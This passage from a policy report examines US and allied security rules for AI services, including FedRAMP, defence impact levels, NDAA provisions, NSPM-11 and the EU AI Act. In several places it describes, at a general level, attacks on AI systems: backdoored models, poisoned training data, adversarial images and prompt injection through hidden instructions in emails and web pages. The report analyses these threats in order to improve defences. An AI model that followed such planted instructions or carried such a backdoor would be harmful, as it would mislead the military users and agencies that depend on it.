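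In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at four Russian air bases, including Olenya, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The Insider notes that the bombers had little protection beyond tyres on their fuselages. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that Ukraine had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to hit the weak spots. The tyres did not save the aircraft, but human pilots also flew the drones and could recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the attack does not show whether the tyres confused the software.

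### What incident databases count

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compare nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, with counts they updated in July 2026. The table shows five of these collections.

| Collection | Entries | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | Press and research papers |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Reports by registered users |
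| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Press and research papers |
| A later collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Press and research papers |

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near-harms of every kind, including many without an attacker, such as an unfair decision by a model, so its large totals are not counts of attacks. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so counting reports would overstate the number of incidents fourfold. The database lists the Pravda network as one incident, and a press article attached to it, AI Incident Database's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025), repeats NewsGuard's figure of 33 percent.

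Apruzzese and colleagues searched this database and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. But *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that the existing databases depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and that disclosure is not mandatory. Definitions also exclude some cases. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as a security incident only if it leads to harm, so EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw with no known victims, would count as a vulnerability, not an incident.

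The number of recorded cases is roughly

attacks × share that victims notice × share of those that become public

A database of five cases could result from 20 attacks or from 5,000. The total is 20 if victims notice half of all attacks and half of those become public, and 5,000 if victims notice 1 percent and a tenth of those become public.

A company can at least estimate what share of attacks its own staff notice. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers carry out the attacks they fear on their own systems and check that the logs reveal them. If staff notice 5 of 50 test attacks, their detection rate is about 10 percent, and three real attacks in the records would suggest about 30 in all. This estimate is crude because real attackers may use methods that the testers did not try. If staff notice none of the 50, the absence of recorded attacks is no evidence that none occurred.

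## Government and military rules for cloud services that host AI

The US government reviews cloud services before agencies put data on them, because an agency can rarely test a rented service the way a company can test its own systems, by attacking them to find out what its staff would notice. Most of the review's requirements date from before language models, and the government now applies them to services that host AI.

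### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets many agencies reuse one security review. The cloud provider documents its safeguards, an independent assessor checks them, and each agency reads the results and decides whether the service suits its purpose.

FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, uses a set of specific requirements called controls. The more harm a breach would do, the more controls apply. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156 for Low impact, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. FedRAMP acknowledges that providers typically have to build a separate "gov cloud" for this route, with its own infrastructure and compliance team.

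FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, relies more on evidence that software collects from the running service. It left the pilot stage in June 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

The new rules sort services into four classes. Class A is for pilots and very low-risk uses. FedRAMP (2026) describes Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate, and plans to offer 20x certification in Class D, the top class, in early 2027. But it tells agencies not to treat the classes as equivalents of the old levels. A class shows how much evidence a provider has promised to share, so a Class C service is not necessarily safer than a Class B one. A provider with excellent security may choose Class B to keep its prices down.

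FedRAMP prioritised popular chatbots for authorisation. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and qualified because of its business features, its guarantee to keep customers' data separate, and demand from more than five large agencies. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API.

### Impact levels and what a customer inherits

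The Defense Department adds its own requirements, which depend on the data a service will hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, publishes them in a guide for cloud providers. The guide groups the requirements by impact level (IL), and IL1 and IL3 no longer exist.

| Level | Data it covers | Baseline for secrecy and integrity |
|---|---|---|
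| IL2 | Public or other low-sensitivity information | Moderate |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled data | Moderate |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | High |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High |

A service with FedRAMP Moderate approval can hold IL2 data without a separate military review, according to DISA. Higher levels require extra controls, and IL6 data must stay in a dedicated cloud. Intelligence agencies offer approved services for data classified above Secret.

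DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) describes a two-step approval. DISA first grants a provisional authorisation to a particular service, not the whole company. The official responsible for a military system then considers how that system will use the service and formally accepts the remaining risk.

If the contractor builds the air force's image service on an approved commercial cloud, it inherits the cloud's guards, locked buildings, hardware security and tenant isolation, and does not have to prove them again. It also inherits any failings, and may lose its own authorisation if the cloud loses its. The contractor's application still needs a separate assessment, because the cloud's approval does not cover the contractor's code. The air force must manage its own accounts and settings. These reviews would not normally reveal the white-stripe backdoor.

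### From a commercial API to a classified network

A developer first sells its model to almost anyone through a commercial API. Its engineers may work in several countries, and the developer can change the model or its filters at any time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes how the FedRAMP version differs from the company's ordinary business product. Government customers send API requests to a separate address, get fewer features and face tighter access restrictions. ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. New models arrive as OpenAI releases them, but programmers who want the command-line coding tool must use one exact version, with a settings file they may not alter. Repairs to that tool do not reach agencies until OpenAI approves a newer version for them. Federal rules also require encryption software that has passed a government-recognised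 test.

At the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5), only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents may handle the military's data. Traffic passes through gateways that the department monitors, and at IL5 the provider separates federal customers from its other customers.

At **Impact Level 6 (IL6)**, the provider installs another copy of the model in a cloud that connects to the military's Secret network and has no link to the internet. The cloud's operators must be US citizens with a Secret clearance. NSA-approved equipment encrypts data that travels between sites. Staff have to bring each new model or software fix through a controlled transfer point and check it before anyone can use it. The developer can't see how people use the model because the logs stay inside the cloud.

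Top Secret work needs another separate region, with higher clearances and approval from the intelligence agencies. Amazon opened a Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret one in 2017. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, 14 months after the model's public release. That copy could read files but not learn from them, so one analyst's secrets could not end up in the model's weights and reappear in its answers to another.

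Impact levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. An impact level describes the customer's data, while a security level describes the attackers that the developer can stop from stealing its weights. A model can run on an IL6 network while the developer's original copy is protected only to about SL3, in which case a thief would target the developer's copy instead of the military's.

### How many people use these services

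The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract from December 2022 worth up to $9 billion. Under it, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services at every classification level from unclassified to Top Secret. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, for unclassified work up to Impact Level 5 (IL5).

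Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Military Times reports both figures as monthly users. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, dates the 80,000 figure to before Michael took office, nearly a year earlier.

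The daily figure is almost certainly wrong. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) relays an official count of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by May. That is

57 million ÷ 1.3 million ≈ 44 prompts per user

in a little over five months, or about two a week. If 1.5 million people each sent just one prompt per working day, they would reach 57 million in under eight weeks. Some users joined late, but the site had already had 1.1 million "unique users" early in the year, according to DefenseScoop.

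Michael's figure of 1.5 million monthly users is possible but doubtful. On 23 June the department's Chief Digital and AI Office said over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). His figure is so close to this total that he was probably counting everyone who had ever tried the site. Use has clearly grown a lot, but the claim of nearly nineteenfold growth in six months may compare regular users with people who logged in once. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody has yet shown whether the work users produce with it is any good.

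In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Four of the eight are the providers for the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), so the same few companies supply much of the computing and some of the models.

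### How the rules bear on the four attacks

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the 46 practices for which 20x providers give evidence. Most address hacking. Providers have to use phishing-resistant logins, give each account only the access it needs, replace keys regularly, restrict inbound and outbound network traffic, and keep logs that an intruder cannot easily change. These are sensible responses to the recorded break-ins. At Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents found a shared credential with full administrator rights, which the rule on minimum access is meant to prevent.

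Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that providers must report some incidents in as little as 15 minutes. That would help other customers react quickly, but only after the provider notices the intrusion, and Google took 18 months to catch Linwei Ding.

The same practices make it harder to break in and steal weights. They fall short of RAND's proposals because no indicator limits how much data may leave a server that holds weights. None of the indicators addresses distillation either. Restricting a service to government staff keeps out most people who would copy the model this way, but the commercial version of the same model is still on sale.

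The rules barely address poisoned training data. The closest requirement is to check the integrity of files and software with cryptographic methods such as hashes, but these do not help if the data was poisoned before the provider recorded the hashes. The supply chain indicators could cover datasets and downloaded models, though they do not mention either.

The nearest match for **crafted inputs** is input validation, an older control that FedRAMP links to three of the indicators. It requires software to check that an input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. A photograph of a painted launcher or an email with hidden instructions would pass this check because its form is valid. GenAI.mil can read uploaded documents and web pages, and its users have set up hundreds of thousands of agents, so hidden instructions could enter in many places.

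Adding a 47th indicator would not be enough for FedRAMP to close this gap. An assessor can see whether a provider keeps logs or encrypts its disks, but nobody can reliably certify that a large language model has no backdoor, as the TrojAI programme found, or that no wording will get past its training. A rule that required such proof would either exclude every model or encourage empty promises. Assessors could, however, check records of where training data came from and whether an agency has limited what its AI agents can do. The existing rule on minimum access already supports such limits if agencies apply it to AI agents as strictly as to people. OpenAI's restriction on web search may also help a little, because the search does not contact the attacker's website while the user is working, although a stored page can still contain hidden instructions.

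### Engineers in China and their American escorts

The rules about staff failed in a case that ProPublica revealed in July 2025. For nearly a decade, Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, including some with IL4 and IL5 data. The engineers were not allowed to access the systems directly, so they gave instructions to an American "digital escort" with a security clearance, who typed in the commands (Nextgov, *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems*, 2025).

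Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to judge the commands they were typing. If an engineer had supplied a script that repaired a server and also copied its passwords, an escort might have run it without noticing. The arrangement restricted who could enter commands but not who decided what they were. ProPublica showed that this created an opportunity for spying or sabotage, though there is no public evidence that anyone used it.

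Microsoft had devised the escorts to satisfy officials who were worried about its foreign employees, according to ProPublica. The company said it had disclosed the practice to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, and it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers, so an official who relied on it could not have weighed the risk.

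Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud contracts (The Japan Times (2025)). Hegseth said that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" have access to the department's systems. In August, however, the department told ProPublica that using foreign engineers with escorts might still be an acceptable risk. Later that month Hegseth ended the programme and said he expected all contractors to do the same, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports that the department then formally banned the use of personnel based in China. Microsoft also had engineers in India and the European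 Union working on these systems, so a ban that names only China is much narrower than Hegseth's first statement.

DISA has since revised its guide. The new version changes the requirements for staff and their electronic access at IL4 to IL6, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). InfusionPoints, which sells compliance services, notes that providers cannot fully control how long background investigations and clearances take.

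Auditors had already found that officials did not always follow the rules. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of 24 large agencies had used some cloud services without the required FedRAMP approval. In February 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general found that military officials had approved systems for commercial clouds without reviewing all the required documents about the clouds' risks. Both audits predate GenAI.mil and FedRAMP 20x. The second is still relevant to inheritance, because an official who does not read the provider's file inherits the provider's weaknesses without knowing what they are. In the escort case, even a careful reader of Microsoft's plan would have missed the main weakness.

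### Commercial clouds or isolated facilities

Large commercial providers employ more security specialists than most agencies could hire, and can fix a flaw on all their machines within hours or days. At an isolated facility, staff have to bring the fix in from outside. If they bring in updates once a month, a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's container toolkit could stay open for up to 30 extra days. Isolation would not block an attack that uses this flaw, because the attack arrives inside a container.

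One mistake by a commercial provider can expose many customers. For example, a stolen Microsoft signing key exposed 22 organisations. Remote maintenance also gives more people a way in. Isolating the network removes most of these routes, which is why RAND requires it for Security Level 5 (SL5).

Michael argues that the Pentagon cannot rely on commercial providers for enough capacity, because Secret and Top Secret work needs an isolated cloud that only the department can use. The department has asked for nearly $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for its "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. His argument supports isolation better than it supports government ownership, since Amazon and Microsoft already build isolated regions for classified work, with cleared staff. Ownership would give the department more control over capacity and over who enters the building, but the department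 would have to find engineers to run the facilities.

Under either arrangement, the department still depends on the companies that make the models. The May agreements excluded Anthropic after it refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A military unit that had built its work around Claude would have to replace it for reasons unrelated to any security flaw. An isolated copy could keep running for a while, but the department would still need the developer for the next version.

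Models with public weights make the military less dependent on a supplier, since it can keep and modify its own copy. But an enemy can download the same weights and test camouflage on them. For an image service, this could be a worse problem than a difficult supplier.

For routine unclassified work, an approved commercial cloud seems the better choice, because an agency is more likely to fall behind on security fixes than to be targeted by a state's best spies. Isolation is justified for war plans and intelligence. A poisoned model would behave the same way in a commercial cloud or an isolated system.

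America's allies face similar choices but have less control over the suppliers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, which cover matters such as staff vetting and separation between customers. Public bodies use them to judge a service for themselves, without a central certificate like FedRAMP's. This avoids treating a certificate as proof of safety, but it requires expertise that a small public body may not have. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency agreed to buy a Google cloud with no outside connection for the alliance's analysis and training centre. NATO can keep its data on its own premises, but it will still depend on an American company for repairs and new models.

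## Security standards and laws written for AI systems

Cloud rules such as FedRAMP barely cover poisoned data or deceptive inputs. Since 2024, security agencies and standards bodies have published documents that cover both, but nearly all are voluntary. In December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Defense Department to write AI security requirements and put them into its contracts.

### What the guidance tells operators to do

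In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run a model somebody else built. It advises them to examine a downloaded model in a separate area, scan it for harmful code and check its hash or signature before running it on their main network. In 2024 Hugging Face scanned uploaded files, as the guidance recommends, but still ran the ones it had marked as dangerous.

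Once the model is running, the operator should confine it to a hardened container or virtual machine, allow only approved network connections, and keep the weights in isolated storage that few programs can reach. The paper also recommends outside penetration tests and detailed logs. It gives less detailed advice on crafted inputs. Operators should check and clean all model inputs and test the system against attacks after every change, but the paper doesn't define what counts as passing.

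A second joint paper, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), covers the data used to train and run a model. It advises operators to keep a signed record of where each dataset came from, and to allow new entries but no changes to old ones. They should also sign every approved revision of the data and check hashes whenever data moves. The agencies discuss the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. They also warn about drift, a gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate without any attacker, because an operator may mistake drift for an attack or an attack for drift.

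The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly supplies vocabulary and structure. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which they happen. It also describes the limits of known defences. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five situations, such as running a chatbot, running a single AI agent and developing a model. FedRAMP's older route draws on the same catalogue, so assessors could add an overlay to reviews they already do. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Only one of the profile's three parts covers protecting AI systems, while the others cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use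 AI.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) has 13 principles, which cover AI systems from design to the disposal of old models and data. It is more explicit than the American papers about who has to act. For example, developers must publish hashes for model components they pass on, so that recipients can check them. A company that offers a model through an API must have controls against attacks through the API, such as rate limits that make the model harder to copy. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a European standard, EN 304 223, the following winter. The requirements in these documents, even those worded with "shall", bind only organisations that choose to follow them or whose customers insist on it.

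A contractor that followed all this advice would run the air force's image service much more safely, but would not know which attackers it could resist. RAND's levels tie each set of measures to a class of attacker, whereas the guidance mostly lists good practices without specifying how much protection is enough. Congress has asked for guidance closer to RAND's approach. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA must write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. The law allows a classified version, which would be of little use to a developer without staff who hold security clearances.

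### Section 1513

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro calls this an important first.

The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers an AI system's source code, model weights, training data, details of its methods and algorithms, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy. It applies to any company, including a cloud provider, that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department.

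This breadth could close a gap in the cloud rules, which do not protect the developer's own copy of a model that runs on a Secret network. Section 1513 seems to cover that copy too, because the weights are part of a system the department has acquired. It would not cover an unreleased model the department has not bought, or a developer with no defence contract.

The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, "adversarial tampering", and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements should protect the most capable models about as well as the government protects its national security systems. The law does not mention adversarial examples or prompt injection. "Tampering" might include them, but a contractor could reasonably read it as covering only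 changes to the system itself.

To bind contractors, the department has to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, or do something similar. For the image service, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The department publishes the framework, with stricter measures for models that a capable enemy would most want.
2. A new DFARS clause requires contractors to follow the measures that fit their work. The developer might have to limit copies of the weights, while the cloud provider would have to secure the machines.
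3. The air force puts the clause in its contract.
4. Somebody checks that the contractor complies. Congress wants the framework to extend existing programmes, and it names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they meet security standards.

Step 4 was disrupted before step 1 was complete. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information were due to need an independent assessment under CMMC from 10 November 2026. The department suspended that requirement on 13 July, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Contractors must still apply 110 security controls, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and assess themselves. In September officials were still reviewing contractors' suggestions for reform, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*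 (2026). If the AI framework were published now, the programme that should verify compliance with it would rely largely on contractors' self-assessments.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, and the department does not appear to have published a framework since. In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) still listed it among the things to watch. The paper also points to a conflict with Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January, which declared that "speed wins". The law tells the department to weigh the security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, but Hegseth appears to have already decided in favour of speed.

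Two related sections have firmer deadlines. Section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy and a report on threats and safeguards by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An image service used by 200 analysts might therefore not be assessed, although it could affect decisions about air strikes.

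Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argued that the act's AI security provisions addressed the right hazards, though the act had not yet become law. That is a fair judgement of the topics they cover, but the department still has to make most of the hard choices.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

President Trump signed two documents on AI security within four days. One of them, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, sets up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before their release, according to Barron and Teo of the consultancy ML Strategies. A developer may decline the review, so the order does not guarantee that anyone outside the company examines a model's security.

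The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, degrade it, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means". They should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

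The demand is hard to meet in the cloud, because a company that runs a model on its own machines can always switch it off. A contract can forbid and penalize a shutdown, but the company loses the ability to do it only when the copy runs on machines the government controls. Each copy in another building gives thieves another place to steal the model from, and RAND advises developers to keep weights in a few central places. The government would be accepting some risk of theft in exchange for independence from the supplier.

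Requiring approval for changes would make it harder for a hacker who had broken into the developer's systems to send the military a sabotaged update, but it could also delay urgent repairs, such as a new filter against a prompt injection that attackers were already using. Agencies could reduce the delay by approving some kinds of repair in advance, as long as they could verify that an update contained nothing else.

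Several of the memorandum's tasks were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The agencies were to write baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI systems, and the NSA's AI Security Center was to help set up partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships could include shared intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection of data centres. Unlike Section 1513, the memorandum specifically mentions malicious distillation. White House officials review the practices and test methods before publication, and parts may stay classified, so agencies may have met the deadline even though neither is public.

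A narrower Pentagon rule took effect on 8 September. Staff who write software with AI must treat the AI's code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-written change to a function that matters for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Suppliers of approved tools must promise not to use government data or prompts to train public models. The approval rule should limit the damage from a backdoored coding model if the reviewer can spot the problem.

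### Reporting rules and the fiscal 2027 act

On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, a bill that would make large AI contractors report on their security. It covers companies that have or are seeking Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

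These contractors would describe how they vet staff, control access and protect weights, and would confirm every 90 days that the description was still accurate. Vincent explains that they would have 72 hours from discovery to report an acute national security risk such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. The bill's guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary.

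Under S. 5601, the Pentagon would therefore learn how well its suppliers protect their models, but the suppliers would not have to improve that protection. The Pentagon could still switch suppliers if the answers were alarming. The 72-hour limit also does not cover the time before a theft is discovered. If it had applied to Linwei Ding's thefts, Google could have met it and the government would still have learned of them about 18 months late. The Pentagon would also hold an up-to-date collection of information about the leading developers' defences, which would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

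Congress could pass parts of the bill within the next defence act. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. But on 17 November, after elections that gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain.

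Both drafts contain provisions on AI. One proposal would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and would protect disclosures by soldiers, officials and employees of contractors at any tier, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The programme might reveal problems that a company would prefer to keep private. The House version would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until 2035. The law, which encourages companies to share data about attacks, expires in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which supports the extension. If the law lapses, AI developers may be more cautious about sharing the account data that helps them recognise a distillation campaign.

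Civilian purchasing has moved faster. Since 19 October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has had a binding clause for contracts in which an agency obtains a language model that takes in or produces the agency's data. Suppliers must report incidents and changes to the model. They are responsible even if another company controls the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A small firm that builds a tool on another company's model therefore needs the model's developer to promise it the necessary information.

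### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is more explicit than Section 1513 about attacks on models. Its cybersecurity article for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, lists data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Providers will have to take measures against these attacks "where appropriate", but these duties do not apply yet. A separate article already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the air force's image service.

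### What the rules cover

The table shows what protection each document requires or recommends against the four attacks. "Required" means that a law or contract makes protection mandatory, even if only in general terms.

| Document | Theft of the model | Intrusion | Poisoning | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, NIST, UK and ETSI guidance | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Existing rules for defence contractors | Absent, unless the model counts as protected government information | Required | Absent | Absent |
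| Section 1513 | Required once in contracts | Required once in contracts | Required once in contracts | Unclear |
| NSPM-11 (binds agencies) | Required | Required | Required, as part of integrity | Required, as "robustness" |
| S. 5601 (a bill) | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Reports of some failures |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Required | Required | Not named | Not named |
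| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, not yet in force | Required, not yet in force | Required, not yet in force | Required, not yet in force |

American contractors have detailed, binding rules on intrusion but little more than advice on the other threats. If the Section 1513 framework were written into contracts, their obligations on data poisoning would change most.

### What an assessor can check

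Some requirements are easy to verify. Suppose a rule says that two people must approve every change to the code that handles the weights. An assessor can pick 60 changes at random and look for two approvals on each. If one change in 20 actually lacked the second approval, the chance that the sample would miss the problem is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 5 percent

Staff could still approve changes without reading them, but the assessor would know that the procedure existed and that people followed it. An assessor can also count the copies of the weights, measure how much data may leave a server, and try to log in with a former employee's account.

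Such a sample cannot establish that a model is robust against adversarial inputs, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The result of an adversarial test depends on the tester's skill as much as on the model. For example, a rule might allow altered pictures to deceive a model no more than 30 percent of the time, with a fixed limit on how much each colour value can change. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 would have met that standard against an older attack (29.1 percent) but failed it against their own (77.2 percent).

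The rules do not specify how robust an AI system must be. NSPM-11 defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, without specifying the level. The EU Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and tasks the European Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks.

Regulators could name particular attacks that a model has to withstand. This gives every supplier the same test, but developers will train their models to pass it and attackers will use other methods. Regulators could instead require testing by people who design new attacks for each defence, which is closer to what a real enemy would do but makes results hard to compare. Or they could regulate what happens after the model has been fooled. An assessor can check whether an AI agent that reads outside email can also send out confidential files, and whether analysts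 review a sample of the pictures in which the image service found nothing. This last approach seems the most useful for now, because nobody has to prove that the model cannot be deceived.

To check for poisoning, an assessor can inspect provenance records and hashes. As with the cloud reviews, however, nobody can certify that a finished model has no backdoor.

### Whether standards reduce breaches

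The AI standards are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence comes from older rules. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including access control and timely software updates. The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer claims on cyber insurance. The protections probably help, but careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so some would have made fewer claims anyway.

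The evidence on reporting laws is stronger, though the measured effect is much smaller. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states that began requiring companies to disclose data breaches at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. Comparing states before and after the change removes much of the bias from careful companies selecting themselves. But the laws help partly because people who hear of a breach can protect their accounts, and nobody can cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a card. The 72-hour notice in S. 5601 may therefore have less effect on the harm from a theft, although it could help other developers stop the same attacker.

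CMMC suggests that companies may not follow security rules even when their contracts require it. Its next phase was probably halted partly because companies had difficulty meeting standards that already applied to them, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. If so, many contractors had presumably been less secure than their contracts required.

### Should the standards be mandatory?

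The economic case for requiring security by law is that a developer does not pay the full cost of a theft. In an invented example, better security costs a company $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a model by 5 percentage points. If the loss would cost the company $1 billion, the protection is worth only $50 million a year to the company, which will not buy it. If the theft would also do $9 billion of damage to the rest of the country, the protection is worth $500 million a year in total and should be required. A rule for all developers would also keep a company that spends on security from falling behind rivals that would otherwise not.

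Anthropic has admitted that its defences are insufficient against advanced state-backed hackers. Supporters can also cite this as a sign that years of advice have left the leading developers exposed, but it is weaker evidence against voluntary standards than it looks, because a developer could follow the published guidance and still be unable to stop a capable state.

Opponents first object to the cost. The Small Business Administration put the cost of complying with CMMC at close to $600,000 for some companies and said that it affected more than 100,000 small businesses. That amount is 30 percent of a $2 million contract but only 0.6 percent of a $100 million contract, the threshold in S. 5601. Cost is therefore a strong objection to applying the same rules to every supplier, but a weak one to applying them to the largest developers. Rules that drove out small suppliers would also increase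 dependence on single vendors, a problem raised in NSPM-11.

Hegseth argued in his January strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite behave as intended. A delay could matter in a war, but the argument is less convincing for protecting model weights, since a stolen model gives the enemy the same advantage that moving fast was meant to secure. Some security measures, such as physical login keys, hardly slow anyone down, but strict limits on researchers' access to weights do. For those limits, the department would have to compare the harm from delay with the harm from theft.

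Rules also go out of date. NVIDIA's advice to turn on error correction worked for about a year before researchers found a way around it. Section 1533 allows 18 months for an assessment framework, during which developers will release several generations of models. Congress can limit the problem by writing the goal into law and leaving the technical details to documents that agencies can revise, which is largely how Section 1513 works. But the department can also make those details weak, and it can let them go out of date because the section does not require it to revise the framework. Under NSPM-11, by contrast, agencies must review their AI guidance every year.

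Industry has already influenced the civilian rules. The GSA proposed its clause in March 2026, revised it in June after criticism and narrowed it again in September, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June version covered any use of a language model on government data, while the final one leaves out tools that contractors use only incidentally. This change spares many companies needless paperwork, but a tool used incidentally can still leak data.

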